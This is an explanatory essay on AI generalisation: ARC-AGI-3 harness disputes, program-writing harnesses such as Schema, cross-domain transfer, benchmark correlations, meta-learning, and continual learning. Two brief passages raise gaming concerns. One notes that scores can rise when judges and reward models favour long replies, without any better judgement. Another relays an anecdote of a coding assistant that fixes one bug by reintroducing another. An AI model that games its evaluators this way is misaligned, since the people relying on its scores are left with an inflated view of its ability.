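OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% score puzzling because the model had beaten commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest entries once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

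Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every move, and in long games it also lost its early observations. This is an especially serious handicap for exploration, because a player that touches a marker to decide between two explanations gains little if it has forgotten both by the next turn.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products: retained reasoning, which keeps the model's earlier thoughts in its input, and compaction, which summarises a long record and lets the model continue from the summary. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. The model spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to reinterpret the whole game. OpenAI gives only the combined gain, so its figures don't show how much each setting contributed.

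The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but those scores come from different games. The public games are easier. Under the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports 4.9% and 1.4% for Opus 4.8, respectively. Sol may have been better than Opus 5 with the right settings, but this comparison doesn't show that.

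### Which harness is fair

The Foundation had good reasons for a bare harness. It wanted to measure the model, not the ingenuity of the people who build software around it. With one hand-made harness, Opus 4.6 nearly solved one game but made no progress on another. The Foundation also wanted to test every developer's model under the same conditions. Its human testers received no tools or advice on strategy, so it saw no reason to give models any.

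OpenAI responds that no test harness is neutral. The company trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way, so a test that deletes the reasoning measures a system nobody uses. The human comparison arguably supports OpenAI, because the human testers could remember their thoughts from one keypress to the next.

Chollet accepted much of this. In replies reported by The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any API customer can use. He said that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but he considered this acceptable if the tester clearly reports settings and costs. It was also unclear whether the older interface that ARC Prize used for OpenAI's models lacked features that Anthropic's already had. If it did, part of Opus 5's lead over Sol in July came from the interface.

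When Astra was released, ARC Prize tested it in two setups. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 with the Standard harness and 98.6% for $17,332 with the Provider Adapter. The much-quoted 99.9% is the Provider Adapter result at high effort, which cost $18,817. With the Standard harness, more thinking lowered the cost because Astra needed fewer actions. At medium effort, it scored 38.6% for $48,090.

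*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, criticises the comparison that spread after the launch, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. TNW also points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. This suggests that memory mattered more than the length of deliberation, although Astra may still have reasoned in its visible replies.

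ARC Prize now reports both standard and adapter scores. The standard scores are better for ranking developers' models because the models are tested under equal conditions, but the adapter score is more relevant to whether a current system can explore at all. The adapter contains no strategy for the games, so its memory features alone can't explain how Astra discovered the rules.

### How Astra played

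ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models. It wrote down the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for recording the game's state and planning its moves. In LS20, for example, Astra could use a few characters to record that one touch turns the symbol and that a used station stays empty. In July, Opus 5 had similarly translated games into algebra and written its own equations for reflections.

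Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize puts the reduction at 51.7%. In OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt called this effectively human parity on the benchmark, but the parity is only in actions. The cheapest adapter run in ARC Prize's published results costs more than $300 per game, while the energy a person's brain uses on a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. A retail price and an energy cost aren't really comparable, but the score doesn't count computing, so it can't show that Astra learns as cheaply as people do.

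ARC Prize's account is also observational. It shows that Astra wrote symbolic rules and played well, but not that the rules made it play well.

### Models of the game written as programs

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, tested that connection more directly, though with other models. Schema is a harness in which an LLM agent writes its theory of the game as a program. The program P takes the current frame o, its own memory z and an action a, and predicts the next frame and the next memory:

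(ôₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁) = P(zₜ, oₜ, aₜ).

The agent and the harness then work through four operations, in whatever order the agent chooses:

1. The agent writes or revises the program.
2. The harness replays every past action through it and lists each wrong prediction. A program passes only if the list is empty.
3. A search procedure looks inside the program for a sequence of moves that reaches a target. This costs no real actions. The target can be a win, or a situation that would test an uncertain rule.
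4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction.

In LS20's third level, for example, the program predicted that the symbol would stay orange after a move, but it turned blue. The harness abandoned the rest of the plan and reported the mismatch to the agent, which could then use it to infer the missing rule.

Zeng and colleagues ran Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (at two effort levels) on the 25 public games. They scored 1.2–20.2% in the official harness, 45.4–62.3% in the developers' own programming tools and 86.1–99.2% in Schema. With Fable 5, the best model, the agent used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. NVIDIA (2026) reports a similar gain from its own agent system, AVO, which raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Neither result belongs on the official leaderboard, because the Foundation doesn't count scores on public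 games. It can't rule out that designers used those games while building their systems.

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They used Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines and allowed 2,000 actions per game.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without checks against past actions | 62.3% |
| Without search inside the program | 59.2% |
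| With prose notes in place of a program | 58.8% |
| Without stopping at wrong predictions | 52.4% |

Every part helped, and the recorded games suggest how. In one level, where pieces had to fit together at their connectors, the agent with prose notes kept returning to the same questions about the rules and took 1,219 actions, compared with 279 when it used a program. In another game, the agent without the checks made a revision that improved its predictions for the current level but reduced agreement with the whole record from 97.7% to 65.2%.

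The search result shows that an agent can know the rules without using them well. At the start of LS20's fifth level, the agent without search had a program that matched all 252 recorded moves, but it planned its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete system.

The version of the agent that ignored surprises showed the largest loss. In LS20's second level, it assumed that the energy stations were reusable, continued for 42 actions after its first failed prediction and ran out of energy at an empty station. Across the ten games, 58% of its actions came after its plan had gone wrong. These figures cover one model and ten games, so the components could well rank differently for other models or games.

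Zeng and colleagues conclude that frontier models already had the ability to understand unfamiliar environments and needed the right harness to use it. This is only partly convincing, because the ability belonged to the model and harness together. Opus 4.8 could write the rules, but the harness made it test them against the whole record and stop when they failed, which is a large part of exploring well.

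Newer models seem to need less of this help. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, Zeng and colleagues ran Astra with and without Schema on 21 public games. Schema raised the number of wins from 11 to 19 at medium effort, from 16 to 20 at high effort, and from 19 to 21 at maximum effort. The gain shrank at higher effort partly because there were only 21 games to win, but the trend still fits the Foundation's prediction in April that the most general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models.

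### Larger worlds

The ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Because the games are deterministic, a player can rely on an effect after seeing it once. In an environment where the same action sometimes has different results, a player would have to repeat experiments and estimate probabilities. Neither the games nor Schema's requirement of a perfect match with the record tests that skill.

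MazeBench tests exploration over a much longer time, in a three-dimensional world of 256 connected rooms with 100 hidden gems. Over 36 hours, Astra with Schema took 27,819 actions, visited 139 rooms and collected 33 gems. The top 50 human players had a median of 29 gems and averaged 65,876 actions. After 20,673 actions, Astra had 30 gems with Schema and 23 with OpenAI's programming tool Codex.

Early in the run, the agent learned that a player on ice slides until something stops it, and added this rule to its program. About 25,000 actions later, after the harness had summarised the agent's record at least 20 times, the agent reached a new ice maze. It added the maze's layout to the program, found a 38-move route to the gem and completed the route with no wrong predictions.

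## Transfer to new kinds of task

The agent in MazeBench learned a rule in one ice maze and used it in another. This is near transfer, because the new task closely resembles the old one. In far transfer, the two tasks have little in common on the surface, as when practice in mathematics makes someone a better negotiator. There is no sharp boundary between near and far transfer, and transfer from mathematics to programming lies somewhere in the middle.

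A simple measure compares two gains:

transfer ratio = gain on the target task / gain on the trained task.

Transfer can be measured by dividing the gain in another skill by the gain in the trained skill. If training on mathematics raises a model's mathematics score by 20 points and its dialogue score by 2, the ratio is 2/20 = 0.1. A negative ratio means that the training damaged the other skill. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) proposed a measure for the same purpose, the Transferability Index.

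The ratio is easy to misread because a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another. *GlyphBench* (2026), which compares training on games, mathematics and code, warns that even rewards in mathematics and code aren't directly comparable, because the checks, the problems and the room for improvement all differ. A model that already scores 95% in mathematics can gain at most 5 points there, so the same 2-point gain in dialogue would give a ratio of at least 0.4.

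### What a clean test needs

Researchers can calculate the ratio only if they know what the developer trained the model on, and for commercial models outsiders usually don't. Suppose a new release gains 20 points in mathematics and 15 in dialogue. The developer could have got these scores by training it only on mathematics, with excellent transfer, or by training it on both, with none.

A clean test of transfer adds known training to a copy of a model. *GlyphBench* trains one version on games, one on mathematics and one on code, all starting from the same copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. It then tests their reasoning on a separate collection of problems.

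The target tasks should also be new to the model. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) uses six outside benchmarks, four of which came out after the researchers had collected their training data. *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, asks the model to find the single best move in each of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. Epoch AI goes further by keeping the game, the prompt and the positions secret. This makes the test hard for developers to prepare for, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how unfamiliar the test is.

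Finally, a model may score higher because it has learned to format its answers correctly. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, with a program checking each one. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of math problems, rose from 13% to 65%, but some of that gain may come from better formatting. The paper treats GSM8K, a set of easier school word problems, as the cleaner case because the model already formatted its answers correctly there, and that score rose only from 83% to 88%.

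### Knowledge, feedback and generalisation

The ARC Prize Foundation holds that AI reasoning depends on domain knowledge in a way that human reasoning doesn't. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate any domain that the underlying model knows enough about and that gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. On this view, a model trained on programming learns ways of reasoning about programming, so each new field needs its own data and automatic checks, which companies will build first where they expect a profit.

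The two conditions describe where models succeed, so they may be sufficient for success, but they set a limit only if they are also necessary. To show that, the Foundation would need evidence that models fail when one condition is missing. The contrast with people also seems overstated, since an excellent reasoner with no medical knowledge can't diagnose a rare disease either.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist reports that he compared them to a student who practises 10,000 hours for programming contests and becomes good at little else. He also described a coding assistant that fixes one bug by introducing another, then brings back the first when the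 user complains. He blamed reinforcement learning for making models too narrowly focused, and companies for choosing training tasks with tests in mind.

This is an experienced researcher's judgement rather than a measurement, and it would be hard to measure. Adults who pick up a skill in a few hours already have decades of other experience, so their speed may come from having learned more useful things beforehand rather than from generalising better than a model.

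### From one game to another

The hand-made harness helped Claude Opus 4.6 on one ARC-AGI-3 game but not on another, which seems to support both claims. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the model scored 97.1% on a known game but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes harnesses that researchers built around three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, and then tested on the full public set, which they hadn't been able to see. With a harness built by a team at Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of TR87, which isn't one of the three games. Without the harness, it scored 0%. On BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness therefore transferred to one game it wasn't built for but not to another.

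The Duke design was also fairly general. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes the team's agent as a coding agent that searches the game logs and writes Python scripts to analyse them. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to a similar design from Tufa Labs, in which a small open LLM writes and runs Python as it plays. GPT-6 Astra later came close to a perfect score with only general memory features, so the failure on BP35 is weak evidence about the best current systems.

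Witness, the private set of puzzle games, gives better evidence. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and the open model Kimi K3, although Opus 5 led Anthropic's Fable models by about 10 points on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

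Guanghan Ning, who built Witness, thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre of game. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize objected that the one bad game could be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Some of the ARC-AGI-3 gain was therefore probably specific to that kind of game, but it's impossible to say how much without knowing what Anthropic trained on.

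### Training experiments

Experiments with open models avoid that problem because the researchers control the extra training. Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics and also compared existing models of different families and sizes. Gains from reinforcement learning transferred to other tasks much better than gains from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning often lost skills outside mathematics. Similarly, in the counterexample experiment, imitation alone left the GSM8K score at about 82%, and the score rose only with reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning may well make models narrower than people, as Sutskever says, but supervised fine-tuning, the usual alternative for teaching a model to solve problems, seems to make them narrower still.

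Transfer between two domains can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Training in any of the four domains improved the model's mathematics, with puzzles helping least. Science improved somewhat after training in other domains, but logic and puzzles improved mostly when the model trained on them directly.

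A likely reason is that the model had already seen a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, so almost any practice in reasoning could help it use that knowledge. This would fit the Foundation's first condition. But *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), where the task was to pick the best of several candidate answers, found that training on code gave only marginal and unstable gains in mathematics. Training on mathematics did improve the choice between programs. The paper notes that software tests are a noisy reward, because a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests and a nearly correct one can fail over formatting.

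*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* used a much more capable model, Kimi K2.7 Code, and 1,700 coding tasks written by experts. Reinforcement learning on these tasks raised the model's scores on all six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. Some of these gains came in two harnesses that the researchers hadn't used in training. On SWE-Marathon, whose projects take several hours, the model solved 5 of 20 tasks after training, up from 1. This 20-point gain comes from four extra tasks, so it could easily be partly luck.

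The paper concludes that the model already had most of the necessary knowledge and that training taught it "a way of finishing work". If so, developers may not need to train every skill in every field, because a habit such as checking that a program runs could be useful well beyond the tasks on which the model learned it. But the training and most of the tests involved software, so this is still fairly near transfer.

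### Correlated benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark generally do well on others, as we would expect if skills transferred widely. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests of the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between tests of different categories. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI also applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that explain most of the differences between models. One general component explained about half of the variance.

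Epoch AI offers two explanations for why AI models' scores on different tasks correlate. In the "deep world", a single underlying ability improves performance on many tasks. In the "contingent world", the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in both. Similarly, if richer schools teach both mathematics and French better, marks in the two subjects will correlate across schools even if neither subject helps with the other.

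The second component is weak evidence for the contingent world. It distinguishes models that are good at agentic tasks but comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding. However, the component was only borderline significant.

Comparing models from different years also inflates the correlations, because almost any 2025 model beats almost any 2019 model at everything. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reduced this effect by analysing shorter periods separately. He used four tests, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, harder mathematics and programming.

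| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the first component explains (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance. With four tests and r = 0.90, that is 3.7/4, or 92.5%, which almost matches the table.

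Krakauer connects the fall to 64% with reasoning models, which pulled ahead more on problems that need long searches than on those that need broad recall. This fits the Foundation's view that reasoning training helps most in checkable domains. But the last period has only four models, and independent random scores for four models would also give a first component that explains around 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer treats the results as provisional.

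### Work that is hard to check

The most important test of the claim that AI will stay limited to checkable work is whether training transfers to tasks such as strategy and judgement. If mathematics training doesn't improve programming, a developer can train on programming directly. But the result of a company's strategy may take years to appear, happens only once and depends partly on luck, so developers have to rely on transfer from other tasks or on someone's opinion of the model's work.

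*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares these two routes. The researchers separately varied the prompts a model practised on and the source of its reward, which was either an automatic verifier or a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. On open-ended tasks, training with a verifier soon stopped improving performance, whatever the prompts. Larger gains required a reward model, and they grew as the prompts became more open-ended. Verifiable rewards alone therefore seem to produce only limited gains on this kind of work.

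Transfer in the opposite direction was surprisingly strong. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved performance in mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics with exact checks. This counts against the Foundation's second condition, at least as a requirement for training, because the reward model gave only approximate feedback. The models had probably learned much of the mathematics already and needed training in how to use it.

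These models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and each training run took only 20–27 hours on one chip, or the equivalent. Other models judged the open-ended answers. If the judges and the reward model both favour long, well-organised replies, the score can rise without any improvement in judgement. The results held with different judges, so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain them, but all the judges could share the same bias. Giving a good answer in a chat is also very different from devising a good strategy.

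A more convincing test would give a model the same real decisions before and after training with verifiable rewards, and score its choices once the outcomes were known. If training raised the share of good choices from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 385 decisions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing that many strategic decisions would be slow and expensive.

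### Adaptability in place of generality

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose replacing artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the field's goal. They would aim instead for an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also fill gaps where people have no ability. They would judge it by how fast it learns new tasks rather than by how many it can already do.

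Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence isn't general either. Evolution fitted people to a limited range of tasks, and even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good only by human standards, since ordinary computers play far better. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

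They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. But the theorem covers all conceivable problems, most of which have no useful structure. The tasks people care about have much in common, including language, cause and effect, and arithmetic, so a broad learner can still do well on them.

Their proposal is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficiency of learning new skills. They criticise his definition mainly because he calls human intelligence general. They say less about how to decide which tasks are important, and that decision could completely change a system's rating.

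Measuring how fast a model learns can also reveal transfer that the simple ratio misses. Suppose an untrained model needs 1,000 practice problems to reach 80% on a new task, while a model trained on mathematics starts with the same score but needs only 600. The transfer ratio is zero because there is no immediate gain, but the earlier training has reduced the practice needed by 40%.

The measure also has to specify whether learning includes retraining by the developer or only what the model learns from use. A developer who can build a new set of training tasks and retrain a model within a week can adapt it quickly, even if the model learns nothing from a week of use. Epoch AI tested learning from use in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), where models played a complex board game repeatedly and showed little sign of improving.

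## Meta-learning and continual learning

A model that doesn't get better at a board game with practice, as in Epoch AI's test, may be learning too little from each game or failing to retain what it learned for the next one. Meta-learning, or training on many tasks, aims to help the model learn more from each game. Continual learning has to carry skill from one game to the next without losing older skills, so it needs some record that remains after the game ends.

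### Two loops

Meta-learning consists of an inner loop, which learns one task from a few examples, and an outer loop, which changes the learner so that it does better on the next task. If θ stands for the learner's settings before a task, D for the practice examples and U for the inner loop's learning procedure, the outer loop minimises

average over tasks of L(U(θ, D)),

where L is the error on fresh test examples from the same task. It doesn't matter how badly the learner performs before it has seen the practice examples.

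In 2017, Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced a well-known version, model-agnostic meta-learning. Here θ stands for the network's initial weights, and U stands for one or a few steps of ordinary training.

Suppose a network has a single weight w and must learn two tasks, A with error (w − 2)² and B with error 4(w − 6)². Ordinary training on both tasks together minimises the sum of the errors, which puts w at 5.2. But if the network may take one training step on each new task, with a step size of 1/8, the best starting point is 2. Task A then needs no learning. Task B starts with an error of 64, but the error is so steep that one step moves the weight to 6, where its error is zero. From 5.2, one step on task A would still leave an error of 5.8.

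In-context learning keeps the weights fixed. The inner loop is the computation the network performs as it reads the examples in the prompt. Pretraining acts as the outer loop, though nobody designed it for that purpose. Every document has its own subject, names and style, and a network that picks these up from the first page will predict the second page better. Unlike a learned starting point, in-context learning requires no further training for each new task and no place to store changed weights, but the model loses what it learned from the prompt once the prompt is gone.

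Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) is the best-known demonstration of meta-learning with rules that combine. People who learn a new verb can immediately understand it with "twice" after it, and critics had argued since the 1980s that neural networks can't reliably do this. Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer on a long series of miniature languages with made-up words. In one language, "fep" might mean that the previous item appears three times, so anyone who learns that "lug" is a blue circle can work out that "lug fep" means three blue circles. The meanings changed from one language to the next, so memorising them didn't help, and the network could reduce its error only by getting better at inferring rules from examples.

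The model did about as well as people on new instructions and made some of the same mistakes. It still failed on tests that required longer outputs than those in its training, so it had learned to combine rules only in the ways its training covered.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

An in-context learner can get an answer wrong because it uses its examples badly or because the examples don't settle the question. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate these two sources of error. For squared error,

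expected error = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

An ideal Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible rule, and updates these probabilities with each example. Its best guess is the average of the rules' predictions, weighted by each rule's probability. The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's answer and this best guess. The posterior variance is the average squared difference between the truth and the best guess, given the examples. The two add up to the model's average squared error because the errors of the best guess average out to zero for any given set of examples.

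A coin shows how this works. Suppose the model has to estimate how often a coin lands heads, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. The variance of this uniform prior is 1/12, or 0.083. After h heads and t tails in n throws, the best guess is (h + 1)/(n + 2) and the variance is

(h + 1)(t + 1) / ((n + 2)²(n + 3)).

With 8 heads in 10 throws, the best guess is 9/12, or 0.75, and the variance is 27/1,872, or 0.014. A model that answers 0.8, the observed share of heads, adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the expected error. A model that ignores the throws and answers 0.5 adds 0.0625. Training can't reduce the expected error below 0.014, because ten throws don't contain enough information. With 80 heads in 100 throws, this minimum falls to 0.0016.

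Wakayama and Suzuki also show how the gap depends on training. Up to constants and logarithms, it is at most

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

for a model that has learned m features from N training prompts with p examples each, where d is the effective dimension of an example and α measures how smooth the ideal predictor is. More features let the model come closer to the ideal, but it then needs more training examples to learn them.

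Training a model on many types of task adds surprisingly little error, because uncertainty about which type it is facing shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. If a coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time, 8 heads in 10 throws favour the biased coin by about 7 to 1, and 80 heads in 100 throws favour it by more than 200 million to 1. A prompt whose inputs differ from those in pretraining does add error, in proportion to the difference.

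These bounds apply to a simplified transformer that gives every example equal weight, and to examples whose order doesn't matter. LLMs mostly process documents, where order matters a great deal. The split into gap and variance is more general and is useful for judging tests of in-context learning. If the prompt contains all the information needed for a task, a model's failures can't come from a lack of information.

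### Learning from an unfamiliar document

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a test, CL-bench. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 documents, which average about 10,400 tokens. A model might have to decide a legal case using the laws of an invented country, or work with measurements of electrons in a magnetic field. Experts invented the material, altered real sources or used obscure ones so that models couldn't rely on pretraining. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

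Ten leading models of late 2025 solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 23.7%, while its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 18.1%. The average was lowest, at 11.8%, on tasks that required finding a law in data or simulating a system.

A task has 16.6 criteria on average, and an answer must meet all of them to pass. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 at medium effort met 76% of the criteria but passed only 22.6% of the tasks. They call most of the failures near misses, which seems too generous, since only 281 of about 1,470 failed tasks missed exactly one criterion. In three quarters of those 281, the missed criterion was a local rule about format, order or required wording. For example, a document may require an exact warning label in the log whenever an event number is missing. A model that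 notices this but leaves out the label fails the task.

Zhong and colleagues then had GPT-5.1 list the document's rules before answering, check its draft against the list and repair it. This raised its pass rate to 28.1%. Gemini 3 Pro and the open model Qwen3.5-27B also gained 5–6 points. GPT-5.1's lists covered 94% of the criteria about local rules, so it could find most of them when the prompt told it to look. It still failed 72% of the tasks, so overlooked rules explain only part of the problem.

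Experiments with smaller models suggest that they can form the right knowledge but fail to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters a long series of unrelated words. The series came from a random walk on a hidden grid with one word in each cell. After enough words, the models' internal activity resembled the grid, in that words in neighbouring cells produced similar activity.

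The models then saw examples of a simple rule, such as answering with the word two cells further down, and had to apply it to a new word. Even on a 4-by-4 grid, they got only about 40% right. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75%. They could therefore infer the rule but had trouble applying it to a map they had worked out themselves.

Leading reasoning models did better, though not reliably. Their advantage may come from writing out intermediate steps, which puts the map into text they can consult. That would fit the experiments on ARC-AGI-3, where agents played better once they wrote the rules down as a program.

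### Practice over several attempts

Reinforcement learning usually rewards each attempt at a task separately, so a model gets no credit for using its first attempt to gather information. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, changed this with a training method they call ORBIT. The model makes three attempts at the same task and keeps the full record of earlier ones in its prompt. If Gᵢ is 1 when attempt i succeeds and 0 when it fails, training maximises

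average over tasks of (G₁ + G₂ + G₃).

Suppose a cautious strategy succeeds 40% of the time on every attempt. A second strategy explores first, so it succeeds 10% of the time on the first attempt but 80% on each of the next two. The cautious strategy does better on a single attempt from a fresh start, but over three attempts the exploring strategy averages 1.7 successes and the cautious one 1.2. The three attempts form the inner loop, and the updates to the weights form the outer loop.

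Lin and colleagues trained open Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, then tested them on two new games, a maze and Mastermind, in which the player guesses a hidden sequence. The 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort on both. It also did much better than models trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the gains grew with model size. At least some of the difficulty models have in learning from experience in the prompt therefore comes from how developers train them, and further training can reduce it.

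It is less clear how far this carries over to other tasks. Lin and colleagues describe the test games as substantially different from the training games, but Mastermind is quite similar to Wordle, since both require deducing a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. The maze is a better test of transfer.

### Keeping what was learned

ORBIT's models forget everything when the session ends. Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, give a general formula for an agent that doesn't:

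(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for whatever the harness stores, and e for the latest experience. Continual learning can change the weights, the store or both.

The simplest way to store what a model has learned is in a longer prompt, but prompt length is limited. Lin and colleagues stopped at three attempts because the Qwen3 models could take in only 32,768 tokens. Summarising the record makes room but can lose information. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites work by Zahn and Chana in which summarising lost 60% of the facts and silently removed some instructions about how to behave.

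Agents can also write notes, with almost no limit on space, and look them up later. But a mistake in the notes can mislead the agent in every later task. Even notes from a successful run can mislead it, because the run may have included useless or harmful steps that didn't prevent success. Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues (2026), in *Holding a Steady Course*, built a system called KEEL that treats each note as a claim to verify. After every task, a model compares the results of automatic checks with what the agent did, and writes skills from the successes and lessons from the failures. KEEL confirms a claim when later use supports it, hides it when new evidence contradicts it, and can replace it with a corrected one.

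Fan and colleagues tested KEEL on 166 tasks in 20 series of related work. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 44.0% of them without notes, 53.6% with a simpler method of saving skills, and 65.7% with KEEL. KEEL raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol by 6.0 points and that of GPT-5.4 by 4.2 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, fell from 37.3% to 28.9%. Fan and colleagues suspect that weaker models write worse notes and have trouble applying them. With Opus 4.6, the notes raised the cost per task from $0.19 to $0.80.

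Most of the benefit came from recording failures. With lessons alone, Opus 4.6 scored 63.9%, so the saved skills added only about three tasks out of 166. The agent tried each task once, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

Learning by changing the weights takes no room in the prompt and requires no search through notes, but it can damage earlier skills. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989. In the example with one weight, a network that has learned task A has w = 2 and no error on that task. If it then trains on task B, w moves to 6 and the error on task A rises to 16.

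One remedy is to penalise changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on. Suppose a network with one weight, w, minimises 4(w − 6)² + 4(w − 2)², where the first term is the error on the new task and the second is the penalty. Then w ends up at 4, and the network does neither task well. A real network has billions of weights, so it may be able to learn the new task mainly through weights that the old one hardly uses. Developers can also mix old examples into the new training, or freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones. The test-time training used on ARC puzzles avoids the problem because each puzzle gets its own temporary copy of the weights.

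Another obstacle, besides forgetting, is that every change to the weights requires training equipment and a new round of evaluation and safety tests, as Tablan and colleagues point out. Many organisations can't afford this each time an agent learns something about a customer.

### The Continual Learning Exam

Zhao and colleagues published the Continual Learning Exam in October 2026 to test learning over a series of realistic assignments. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 occupations. Each task has five levels, and an agent has to pass one level to reach the next. In one task, the agent works for a team whose chip uses an outdated processor design. The agent first works out what an upgrade would change, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix to the old design, prepares a security review, and writes a notice about faults in chips already sold. Later levels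 reuse files and findings from earlier ones.

The model's weights stay fixed, but each harness can carry its notes and skills through all 120 tasks. To pass a level, the agent must meet every item on a checklist, which averages 19 items at level 1 and 37 at level 5. Zhao and colleagues ran 17 combinations of harness and model under two conditions. In one condition, the agent could submit its work only once per level. In the other, an agent that failed was told which broad category of requirements it had missed and could submit again. The table shows seven of the combinations.

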